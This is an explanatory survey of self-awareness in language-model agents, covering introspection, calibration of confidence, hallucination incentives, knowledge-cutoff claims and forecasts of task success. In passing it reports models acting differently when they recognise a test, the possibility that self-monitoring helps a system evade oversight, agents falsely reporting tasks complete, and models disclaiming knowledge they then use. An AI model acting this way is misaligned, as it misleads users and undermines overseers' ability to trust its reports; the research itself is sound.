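# Self-awareness in AI agents: what language models know about their own preferences, learning, capabilities and uncertainty

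## What self-awareness means for a language-model agent

Self-awareness in an AI agent is the capacity to make accurate statements about itself, or to act on accurate information about itself. These agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and carry out tasks over many steps by searching the web, editing files, running code and, increasingly, dealing with other agents. Their self-awareness matters in practice. A company that gives an agent a week of programming would want to know in advance if the agent can't do it, and an agent that negotiates for someone needs to know which promises it can keep.

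The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 traits that may help predict how AI agents will treat one another. In it, Cecilia Elena Tilli sums up self-awareness in one question: "Can the agent assess its own preferences, learning, capabilities, and epistemic status?" Epistemic status means how well founded a belief is, and so how sure of it the agent should be.

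An office agent shows knowledge of its preferences if it reports that it would rather draft invitations than reconcile two spreadsheets and then, given the choice, drafts the invitations. An agent that a bank has trained on thousands of cautious lending decisions shows knowledge of its learning if it can tell a customer that it leans towards caution, even though nobody described the training to it. A coding agent assesses its capabilities when it forecasts, before it starts, whether it can repair a fault in a program. An agent that gives the date of a treaty assesses its uncertainty when it adds that it is 70 per cent sure, provided that the answers it gives with that confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time.

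"Learning" can also refer to what an agent will later remember. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models monitor and regulate their own processing, reports that GPT models largely failed to predict their own later memory performance, though it is unclear whether newer versions still do. The survey also treats it as unsettled whether such skills are general or task-specific, so a good result on one of Tilli's four items is weak evidence about the other three.

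### Why measure one property at a time

Researchers have often tested whether agents will cooperate by putting them in small games where cooperation is hard and counting what they do. Tilli doubts that the counts reveal much about real deployments. Simple games resemble few real situations, while in a complicated game an agent may reason poorly and look unwilling to cooperate. Changes of wording that leave the game's structure alone can change what a model does. The famous games also appear in the text that models learn from, so a model may just repeat a textbook answer, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Finally, an agent too weak to pursue its own goal can look cooperative and falsely reassure the experimenter. Tilli expects agents to become better strategists, which would reduce this last problem but not the others.

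Tilli proposes instead that researchers measure whether an agent has a given property, and separately study how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. Researchers can test a single property with many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from general reasoning skill and from accidents of wording. In some cases the tasks are also harder to recognise as tests. Tilli concedes that the approach depends on how researchers define the properties. If they leave out an important one or define it badly, earlier results may lose their value. Tilli therefore keeps the simulated games, but as a check on predictions.

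Tilli does not claim that any property on the list is desirable, since that depends on the agent's other properties and where people deploy it. For example, a self-aware agent that knows its limits can ask for help in time, but Liu and colleagues point out that better self-monitoring might also let a system alter its outputs or internal signals to evade oversight.

The 2026 workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds a distinction between individual properties, which a tester can observe in isolation, and interactive ones, which appear only in relation to other agents. Self-awareness seems to be both. A tester can check an agent's forecast of its own success with just that agent and a set of tasks, but needs another party to see how the agent uses the forecast in a negotiation.

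### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one.

The function's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. The model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which may take months for a large commercial model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller,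 chosen set of examples, and typically takes minutes to hours. Experimenters favour it for studying self-knowledge because it can give a model a new habit without showing it any description of that habit.

A model's context is the text it receives for a given run. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the context from the context window, the hard limit on how many tokens the context may hold, and notes that the quality of a model's reasoning often drops well before that limit. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the surrounding software feeds the earlier turns back in. An agent on a long job therefore can't look back on work that has dropped out of its context.

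As a model processes its context, it computes activations, which are long lists of intermediate numbers that carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. Anyone can read the context, but researchers can see the activations only if they have access to the model's internals and record them.

Engineers build an agent by wrapping the model in ordinary code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness builds the prompts, tracks progress and passes the model's requests to tools such as web search or a command line. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent reasons, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its record of the task, then repeats these steps until it finishes or hits a limit.

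"Itself" can therefore mean either the model or the whole agent. A model that makes errors in long multiplication may be part of an agent that makes none, because the harness supplies a calculator. Van Duijn and colleagues mention agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. They suggest that self-monitoring may also belong to the whole system, with tests and checks built into the harness, rather than to the model alone.

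### Four routes to a correct self-report

Suppose we ask a model without a calculator whether it will multiply 4,837 by 6,291 correctly. It says no, then tries and gets the wrong answer. Its self-report was correct, but it could have become correct in four different ways.

When a model answers that it is bad at long multiplication, it may be repeating its training text, which contains many remarks about language models and arithmetic. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, compares this to learning about oneself from a textbook on human anatomy. The facts are true of the reader, who may not notice that they apply. This knowledge can also be out of date, because training text describes earlier models. A new model that multiplies well may repeat what people wrote about its predecessors.

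A model can use general inference about the question to predict whether it will multiply two numbers correctly, without knowing any facts about AI. If the numbers are long, it will probably get the answer wrong, because long multiplications go wrong more often than short ones. A schoolteacher would make the same prediction about a pupil.

The model may also have observed its own earlier output. If the context includes its answers to three similar arithmetic problems, all marked wrong, it can use them to judge how likely it is to get the next one right. Without marked answers, it can get similar evidence by writing out its working and noticing that two lines contradict each other.

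Alternatively, the model may have access to its internal state. Its activations as it reads the sum contain some information about whether the calculation will succeed, and its answer depends on that information. Only this last route is introspection, a self-report that is accurate because it depends on the state it describes.

A correct "no" looks the same in all four cases, and even a long run of correct answers may not tell them apart. If a model gets 48 of 50 short sums and 5 of 50 long sums right, the rule "yes to short sums, no to long ones" correctly predicts 93 of the 100 results. That rule uses only one fact about the model, that it finds long sums hard. Only the other seven results, two failures on short sums and five successes on long ones, could show whether the model knows anything more specific about its own abilities.

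Testers have to change something to tell the routes apart. Deleting the earlier sums from the context removes the track record. If the sums are equally long and difficult but the model gets only some of them right, general inference can't predict which ones. Fine-tuning the model until it multiplies well shows whether its forecasts follow its new ability or the old reputation. Testers can also alter the model's activations while keeping the text the same and see whether its self-report changes, or ask a second model to forecast the first one's results from the same evidence.

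### Privileged access

That second model stands in for an outside observer. The comparison rests on an old philosophical idea called privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your face, your words or a medical measurement. The paper proposes a strict version for language models with two conditions: an observer with only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and the model can, because its internal states encode it.

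Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a lighter definition that doesn't compare the model with an outside observer. On their definition, a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state and some causal process links the state to the description. In their example, a model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature setting was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but hardly anyone would call this introspection, because anyone holding the thermometer could do the same.

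Song and colleagues repeated the elephant task with four GPT and Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, but they reported a low temperature when asked for a factual one. In a second study, each model judged sentences it had written itself and sentences by the other three. No model judged its own temperature more accurately than the others did, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

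I think the first result is more informative than the second because it shows which cue the models were using.

The second is harder to interpret because every model performed at chance, so a tie between self and others mainly shows that these models could not detect the temperature setting. Temperature is also an awkward target because the sampling program applies it after the network has finished its calculation.

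Under Song and colleagues' own definition, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could have the model multiply 4,837 by 6,291 a hundred times and count the correct answers, which would be more reliable than almost any self-report. A quick and fairly reliable self-report could still qualify under this definition, because the hundred runs take far more computation. Aoki and colleagues' definition depends only on what an observer can recover from the texts, however much computation that takes.

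Internal access needs one more restriction, because every word a model writes depends on its activations in a trivial sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with an internal bias towards the word "love". When asked about its thoughts, the model begins "I am thinking about" and the bias then makes the next word "love". The report is accurate, but the model did not recognize the state before writing the word. Genuine internal access requires some internal representation of the state, beyond the state's direct effect on the next word.

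Whether models have privileged access in practice depends on the task. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have it for their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reviews positive and negative experiments and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Liu and colleagues record a more sceptical view, that apparent self-monitoring is a by-product of copying complex patterns in human text. This may well be true of some self-reports, and the comparison with an outside observer is a way to find out which.

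None of this settles whether a model is conscious. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat awareness as a functional capacity that researchers can measure, and distinguish it from subjective experience, for which no convincing test exists. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that a system could in principle monitor its own processing without feeling anything, and that most animals plausibly feel pleasure and pain even though they do poorly on tests of self-awareness.

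### The prisoner's dilemma

Tilli's interest in self-awareness comes from cooperation problems, situations in which rational agents fail to reach an outcome that would benefit them all. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version for AI agents, two companies' agents might share a cluster of computers. Each can keep to its agreed share (cooperate) or quietly take more (defect), and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In the table, the first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

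| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A one more point either way, so it is the dominant action, meaning the better choice whatever the other party does. B has the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

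Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other still defects lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0. But if both cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

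*GT-HarmBench* (2026) notes that human societies built treaties, contracts and regulators over centuries to get around such traps, and that AI systems in similar positions typically lack them. The paper sorts risks among AI systems by the two-by-two game they resemble. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games; in others, the danger is that agents with compatible aims fail to coordinate.

Defecting still gives A a higher average score when A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A averages 2*p* points by cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 points by defecting, so defecting is one point better whatever the value of *p*. But this calculation uses the same *p* for both choices, which assumes that A's choice carries no information about B's. That assumption is open to doubt when A knows that B reasons much as it does.

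## Confidence in its own answers

When a model gives the date of a treaty, the answer alone doesn't show how likely it is to be right. Researchers can get the model's estimate of that likelihood in several ways, which may produce quite different numbers for the same answer.

### Getting an estimate

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to read the probability it gave that answer while producing it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion weights. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the answer letters. In the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right. But both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".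 Free-form answers are harder still, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that is certain who the first US president was may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so that neither gets a high probability.

Kadavath and colleagues let the model write a free answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. This is difficult for models because they tend to find their own answers plausible, but they judged better after seeing several other answers they had given to the same question. The method only partly tests self-knowledge. The prompt doesn't show whether the model or someone else wrote the proposed answer, so the model is checking a claim about the world.

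Before it answers a question, a model can also estimate whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict what share of the model's sampled answers to a question would be right. If the model answers correctly in 12 of 30 attempts, the target is 0.4. The estimate rose when the researchers added a relevant source text or a helpful hint, although they had trained it on questions alone.

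Such training might only teach a model which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, the researchers took two models of about equal ability, trained on different text, and compared how well each forecast its own results and the other's. The models were somewhat better at forecasting their own, which is modest evidence for privileged access.

Ordinary users usually ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model writes "80 per cent" the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the number reflects the probabilities behind the answer. Ackerman (2025) cites earlier work in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* in which large models post-trained on human feedback gave well-calibrated percentages. But Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found almost no relation between stated percentages and accuracy in ten smaller models, as reported in *LLMs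 learn different forms of metacognition*.

Another method needs no self-report. Researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. For a multiple-choice question they can skip the repetition if they can see the model's probabilities. Yax and colleagues calculate

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. If option *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, then *H* is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability.

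Suppose a model gives 97 per cent probability to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, even if the favoured option is wrong and the model has only a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly.

### Scoring the estimates

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions by probability into ten equal-sized groups and average the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate across the groups. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a model that always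 gives 50 per cent confidence scores 0.25.

Two models might answer the same ten questions and each get six right. Model A's stated confidence is 60 per cent for every answer, while model B's is 90 per cent for its six right answers and 70 per cent for its four wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 60% | 70% |
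| Calibration error | 0 | 0.34 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and 60 per cent of its answers are right. But because its confidence never varies, it is useless for deciding which answers to check. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5.

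Model B is badly overconfident. It claims 82 per cent confidence on average but is right 60 per cent of the time. When its answers are grouped by stated confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the six answers given at 90 per cent, which are all right, and 0.7 for the four given at 70 per cent, which are all wrong. A user who knows this pattern can still trust the 90 per cent answers and check the 70 per cent ones.

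Overconfidence like model B's is often easy to fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that models post-trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of the problem. Rescaling can't help model A, because it gives every question the same confidence score.

Liu and colleagues also note that a model may seem good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones just because the task suits it. To correct for this, some researchers use the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that divides sensitivity to one's own errors by skill at the task.

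### Why guessing pays

Even a model with a good sense of its own confidence may not act on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, begin their explanation with pretraining. A model that produces only valid statements must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so whatever makes that judgement hard also causes errors in writing. They prove that the rate of errors in writing is at least about twice the rate of errors in judging, minus some correction terms that are often small. Statements about birthdays are hard to judge because birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't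 seen.

The number of facts that occur exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many never occur at all. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to make errors on at least 20 per cent of birthday questions, even if the text contains no mistakes. But they don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although its output would be a poor imitation of human text.

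Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who select models by these scores favour those that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

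Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points. This is above zero, the score for silence, only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure, with *k* = 3 when it is more than 75 per cent sure, and with *k* = 9 when it is more than 90 per cent sure. With *k* = 0 the threshold is zero, so it should always guess. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

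Whether such a penalty distinguishes the two models from the example depends on *k*. With *k* = 0, both answer everything and score 6. With *k* = 1, both still answer everything but score only 2. Model B loses points here through overconfidence, because it states 70 per cent confidence in four wrong answers. With *k* = 3, model B answers only the six questions on which it is 90 per cent confident and scores 6, while model A, which is never more than 60 per cent sure, skips all ten and scores 0.

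Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before it answers. Testers could then raise the penalty and see whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and its advantage is that the model never has to state a probability. Web search reduces the number of facts a model has to remember, but when the search finds nothing, a test without penalties still rewards a guess.

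### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes figures on this behaviour. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its AA-Omniscience test now has 3,000 open-ended factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

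In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest reasoning setting. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put it at 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

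Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were only about a point apart on Artificial Analysis's overall index, so general ability can't explain why one guessed more than four times as often as the other. Differences in training seem a likelier cause. The guessing rate can also change quickly within one company. In September the firm reported that it fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The September figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis removed, added and corrected questions in October.

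A low rate doesn't necessarily mean few errors. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its rate is 50 per cent. A model that answers 30 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50 has a rate of only 29 per cent, although it gave more wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports accuracy and a combined score that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. A combined score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to *k* = 1 and a threshold of 50 per cent.

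Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties for wrong guesses in the tests that developers care about most, and this has begun to happen. Avoiding wrong guesses now makes up 5 per cent of the firm's main index, while factual accuracy makes up 10 per cent.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A penalty helps only if the model has a useful estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Yax and colleagues studied whether training can give a model such an estimate, and what the model learns from that training.

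Researchers gave ten open-weight models factual multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then added a small set of new weights and an output that read the model's final activations, and trained these to predict that accuracy before the model answered. The test questions covered topics absent from the training questions, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

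Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and every set of questions. Some of the gain may come from the change of format, since the models wrote the first percentages in words, while the later number was read from the activations. The altered copy could also no longer answer questions, so it could only predict how the original model would do.

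The forecasts followed accuracy more closely on arithmetic and consistency more closely on medical questions. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the arithmetic forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, while the medical forecasts had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The medical forecasts were most wrong where the model kept choosing the same incorrect option. Its accuracy on those questions was close to zero, but the forecast never fell below 25 per cent, the level of chance with four options, and was often far higher.

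Yax and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the ones used in training, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with other medical topics. So they also tested each trained model on all the other sets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every set.

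The pattern also held across 38,581 individual test questions. Forecasts followed consistency more closely on questions that were further from the training questions. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

The paper compares the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, because the model uses its own internal state, namely how concentrated its probability is on one answer. It compares the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge, because during training the model receives information about how well it does on certain kinds of question, which an outside observer could use just as well.

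Two further results support this reading. Consistency tracking appeared early in training, before accuracy tracking. When the researchers read the activations halfway through the network, they still found consistency tracking but little accuracy tracking. The consistency signal therefore can't come only from the output stage, where the model's answer probabilities are already available.

Asking a model how sure it is may not catch its confident errors. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If it gives the same wrong date in 97 of 100 attempts, neither repeating the question nor using a trained estimate of consistency will expose the mistake. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from the inside. If so, catching them would require an outside check, such as a reliable source or a record of the model's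 results on similar questions.

Humans may have a related problem. In a 2021 experiment cited in the paper, people's confidence in what they saw tracked their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

The study used fairly small models that weren't allowed to reason. A larger model might find some confident errors by working through the problem and reaching a contradiction, as in the long multiplications of the previous section. This seems less likely to help with an isolated fact such as a birthday.

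An earlier training method had a similar limit. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it would know an answer. Its estimates still helped to separate questions it could and couldn't answer in arithmetic, computer code and story completion, but the percentages were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

Another approach is to make a model's claims of knowledge agree with its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" After fine-tuning, it named lignite both times. In another example, the original model admitted it didn't know when asked directly, but invented an answer when asked whether it knew. The fine-tuned model declined both times. Removing such contradictions makes a model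 easier to rely on, but it needn't remove confident errors, because a model can consistently claim to know a false answer and then give it.

### Acting on confidence without reporting it

Ackerman looks at models' choices rather than what they say about themselves, because a self-report may only repeat training text. Psychologists do something similar with animals, which can show uncertainty by skipping a difficult trial.

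In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model chooses whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's number of right answers. Before the game, the model sees the teammate's results on earlier questions, so it can estimate the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 60 per cent of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60 per cent. The teammate's accuracy serves the same purpose as the threshold *k*/(1 + *k*) in a test with penalties.

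Ackerman had already tested each model separately on all the questions and knew which ones it tended to get wrong. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate more of these. But a model might also delegate questions that simply look hard, such as long ones or ones full of chemical formulas. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, length, unusual characters and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the analysis also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

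Many of the models still showed some ability to choose well, and newer ones generally did better, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models from 2024 and 2025 and four sets of questions, the correlation between being right in the earlier test and choosing to answer in the game never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed the ability on all four sets.

For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also compared the delegation choices with the entropy of the models' earlier multiple-choice answers. This correlation reached almost 0.5, so delegation seems to follow how undecided a model is more closely than whether it is right. This fits the results of Yax and colleagues, whose consistency measure is also based on entropy, and Ackerman's result comes from larger models that had no special training in forecasting their accuracy.

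Poor choices in the game don't always mean poor self-knowledge. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and Ackerman suspects that post-training had made them reluctant to defer. An interim report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many. The same general pattern appeared in a version without a teammate, where models could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate can't be the main cause. These models may have had a usable sense of their confidence but set the wrong threshold for acting on it.

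### Knowing what it knew on a given date

Confidence also matters when a model is supposed not to know something. Financial firms backtest forecasting methods by applying them to past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. With a language model, this works only if the outcome wasn't in its training text. Testers may ask the model what it knows, tell it to answer as if it were an earlier date, or rely on the developer's stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

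Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested all three precautions with a benchmark called FinDendro. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. A model first tries to choose the right value from a short list. In a separate prompt, it chooses again and claims either to know the value or to be guessing.

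Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could do well by repeating the previous value without knowing the new one. Qian and colleagues therefore excluded the numerical facts for which this works, and weighted the Federal Reserve's decisions so that always answering "unchanged" gave no advantage. This left 1,340 facts, on which chance accuracy is about 27 per cent. The table gives accuracy on these facts and the share of all 2,226 facts that each model claimed to know. The last two columns show how often each model was right on facts it claimed to know and on facts it said it didn't know.

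| Model | Accuracy | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, knew the most facts but often denied knowing them. It said it didn't know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then correctly "guessed" 55.51 dollars. The small Qwen model, by contrast, claimed to know about twice as much as it did. GPT-4o knew much less than GPT-5, but its claims separated known from unknown facts better. Among facts from the same period, GPT-4o's accuracy was 39 percentage points higher on those it claimed to know than on the others, compared with 18 points for GPT-5.

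GPT-5 had some reason to deny knowing these facts. The prompt set no threshold for "knowing", and a model that is 60 per cent sure of a share price could fairly say that it doesn't know it. GPT-5 seems to have applied a strict standard, since it was right on 95 per cent of the facts it did claim to know. Its denials are still unreliable for a backtest, because even a half-remembered outcome spoils the forecast. Among the facts it said it didn't know, GPT-5 chose the right value for 75 per cent of those from the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33 per cent of later ones.

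Models may also be wrong about when their knowledge ends. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, until the first quarter of 2023. Its developer's stated cutoff was December 2023. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff, although it misjudged many individual facts from before then.

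Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date changed what it claimed to know much more than it changed its accuracy. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict a value without giving a date, it claimed to know the outcome already in 39 per cent of cases. When they told it to assume that the outcome still lay in the future, the share dropped to 1 per cent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 per cent. GPT-5 was partly following instructions, since someone on the earlier date wouldn't have known the result, but it kept using the knowledge it disclaimed. Qian and colleagues advise testers to use dated facts of their own to measure where a model's knowledge ends, and to run backtests only on periods after that point.

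## Predicting its own success at tasks

Predicting success at a long task differs from judging confidence in a short answer, such as the date of a treaty, because the prediction has to cover every step. To fix a bug in a program, for example, an agent has to find the right files, understand them, change them and check the result. If a fix takes 50 steps and a single wrong step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed in about 61 per cent of its attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed in only about 36 per cent. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so they would do better than this, but an agent that slightly overestimates its accuracy at each step can still greatly overestimate its chance of completing the task.

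### The probability that I succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, give a definition of what the agent has to estimate. Kadavath and colleagues had used P(IK), "probability that I know", for a model's estimate that it can answer a question. Kaddour and colleagues extend this to P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on *M* succeeds at *t* | *I*)

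Here *M* is the model, *t* is the task and *I* is the information available when the forecaster makes the estimate. Before the agent starts, *I* might be a description of the fault and the program's files. Halfway through, it also includes a record of what the agent has done, and at the end it includes the finished repair.

The "I" in the name is rather loose, since the definition only requires the forecaster and the worker to run on the same model. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, they were separate agents with different instructions. Such a forecaster can read what the worker wrote but has no access to its activations, so a good forecast needn't involve introspection.

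In several experiments, models' estimates of their own success didn't improve as they worked through a task. An ideal forecaster's estimates should improve, since it can ignore any extra information that would make them worse on average.

### Judging short tasks in advance

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

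Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. Only the Claude family showed a trend. As general ability increased, its models became less overconfident and apparently better at telling which tasks they would solve, though most were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

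### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each for a single Python task. The model earned a dollar for a correct solution, lost a dollar for an incorrect one, and could decline for free. It estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining each contract. If it accepted, it attempted the task and received the result. The result and all earlier contracts stayed in its context.

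The payoffs match those of a test that deducts one point per wrong answer, so an agent should accept a contract only if its chance of success, *p*, is above 0.5. This rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is roughly right. Suppose an agent puts its chance at 70 per cent on each of 100 contracts but can complete only 40 of them. Following the rule, it accepts them all and expects a net gain of 40 dollars, but it earns 40 dollars on the contracts it completes and pays 60 on the rest, a net loss of 20.

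The researchers chose the tasks so that half the contracts were solvable. They took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, then built all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Accepting every contract and declining every contract both earn nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract.

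This design can't show whether a model knows anything about itself in particular. Every model solved the first group of tasks and failed the second, so a forecaster that knew only which tasks are hard for language models in general could have earned the full amount.

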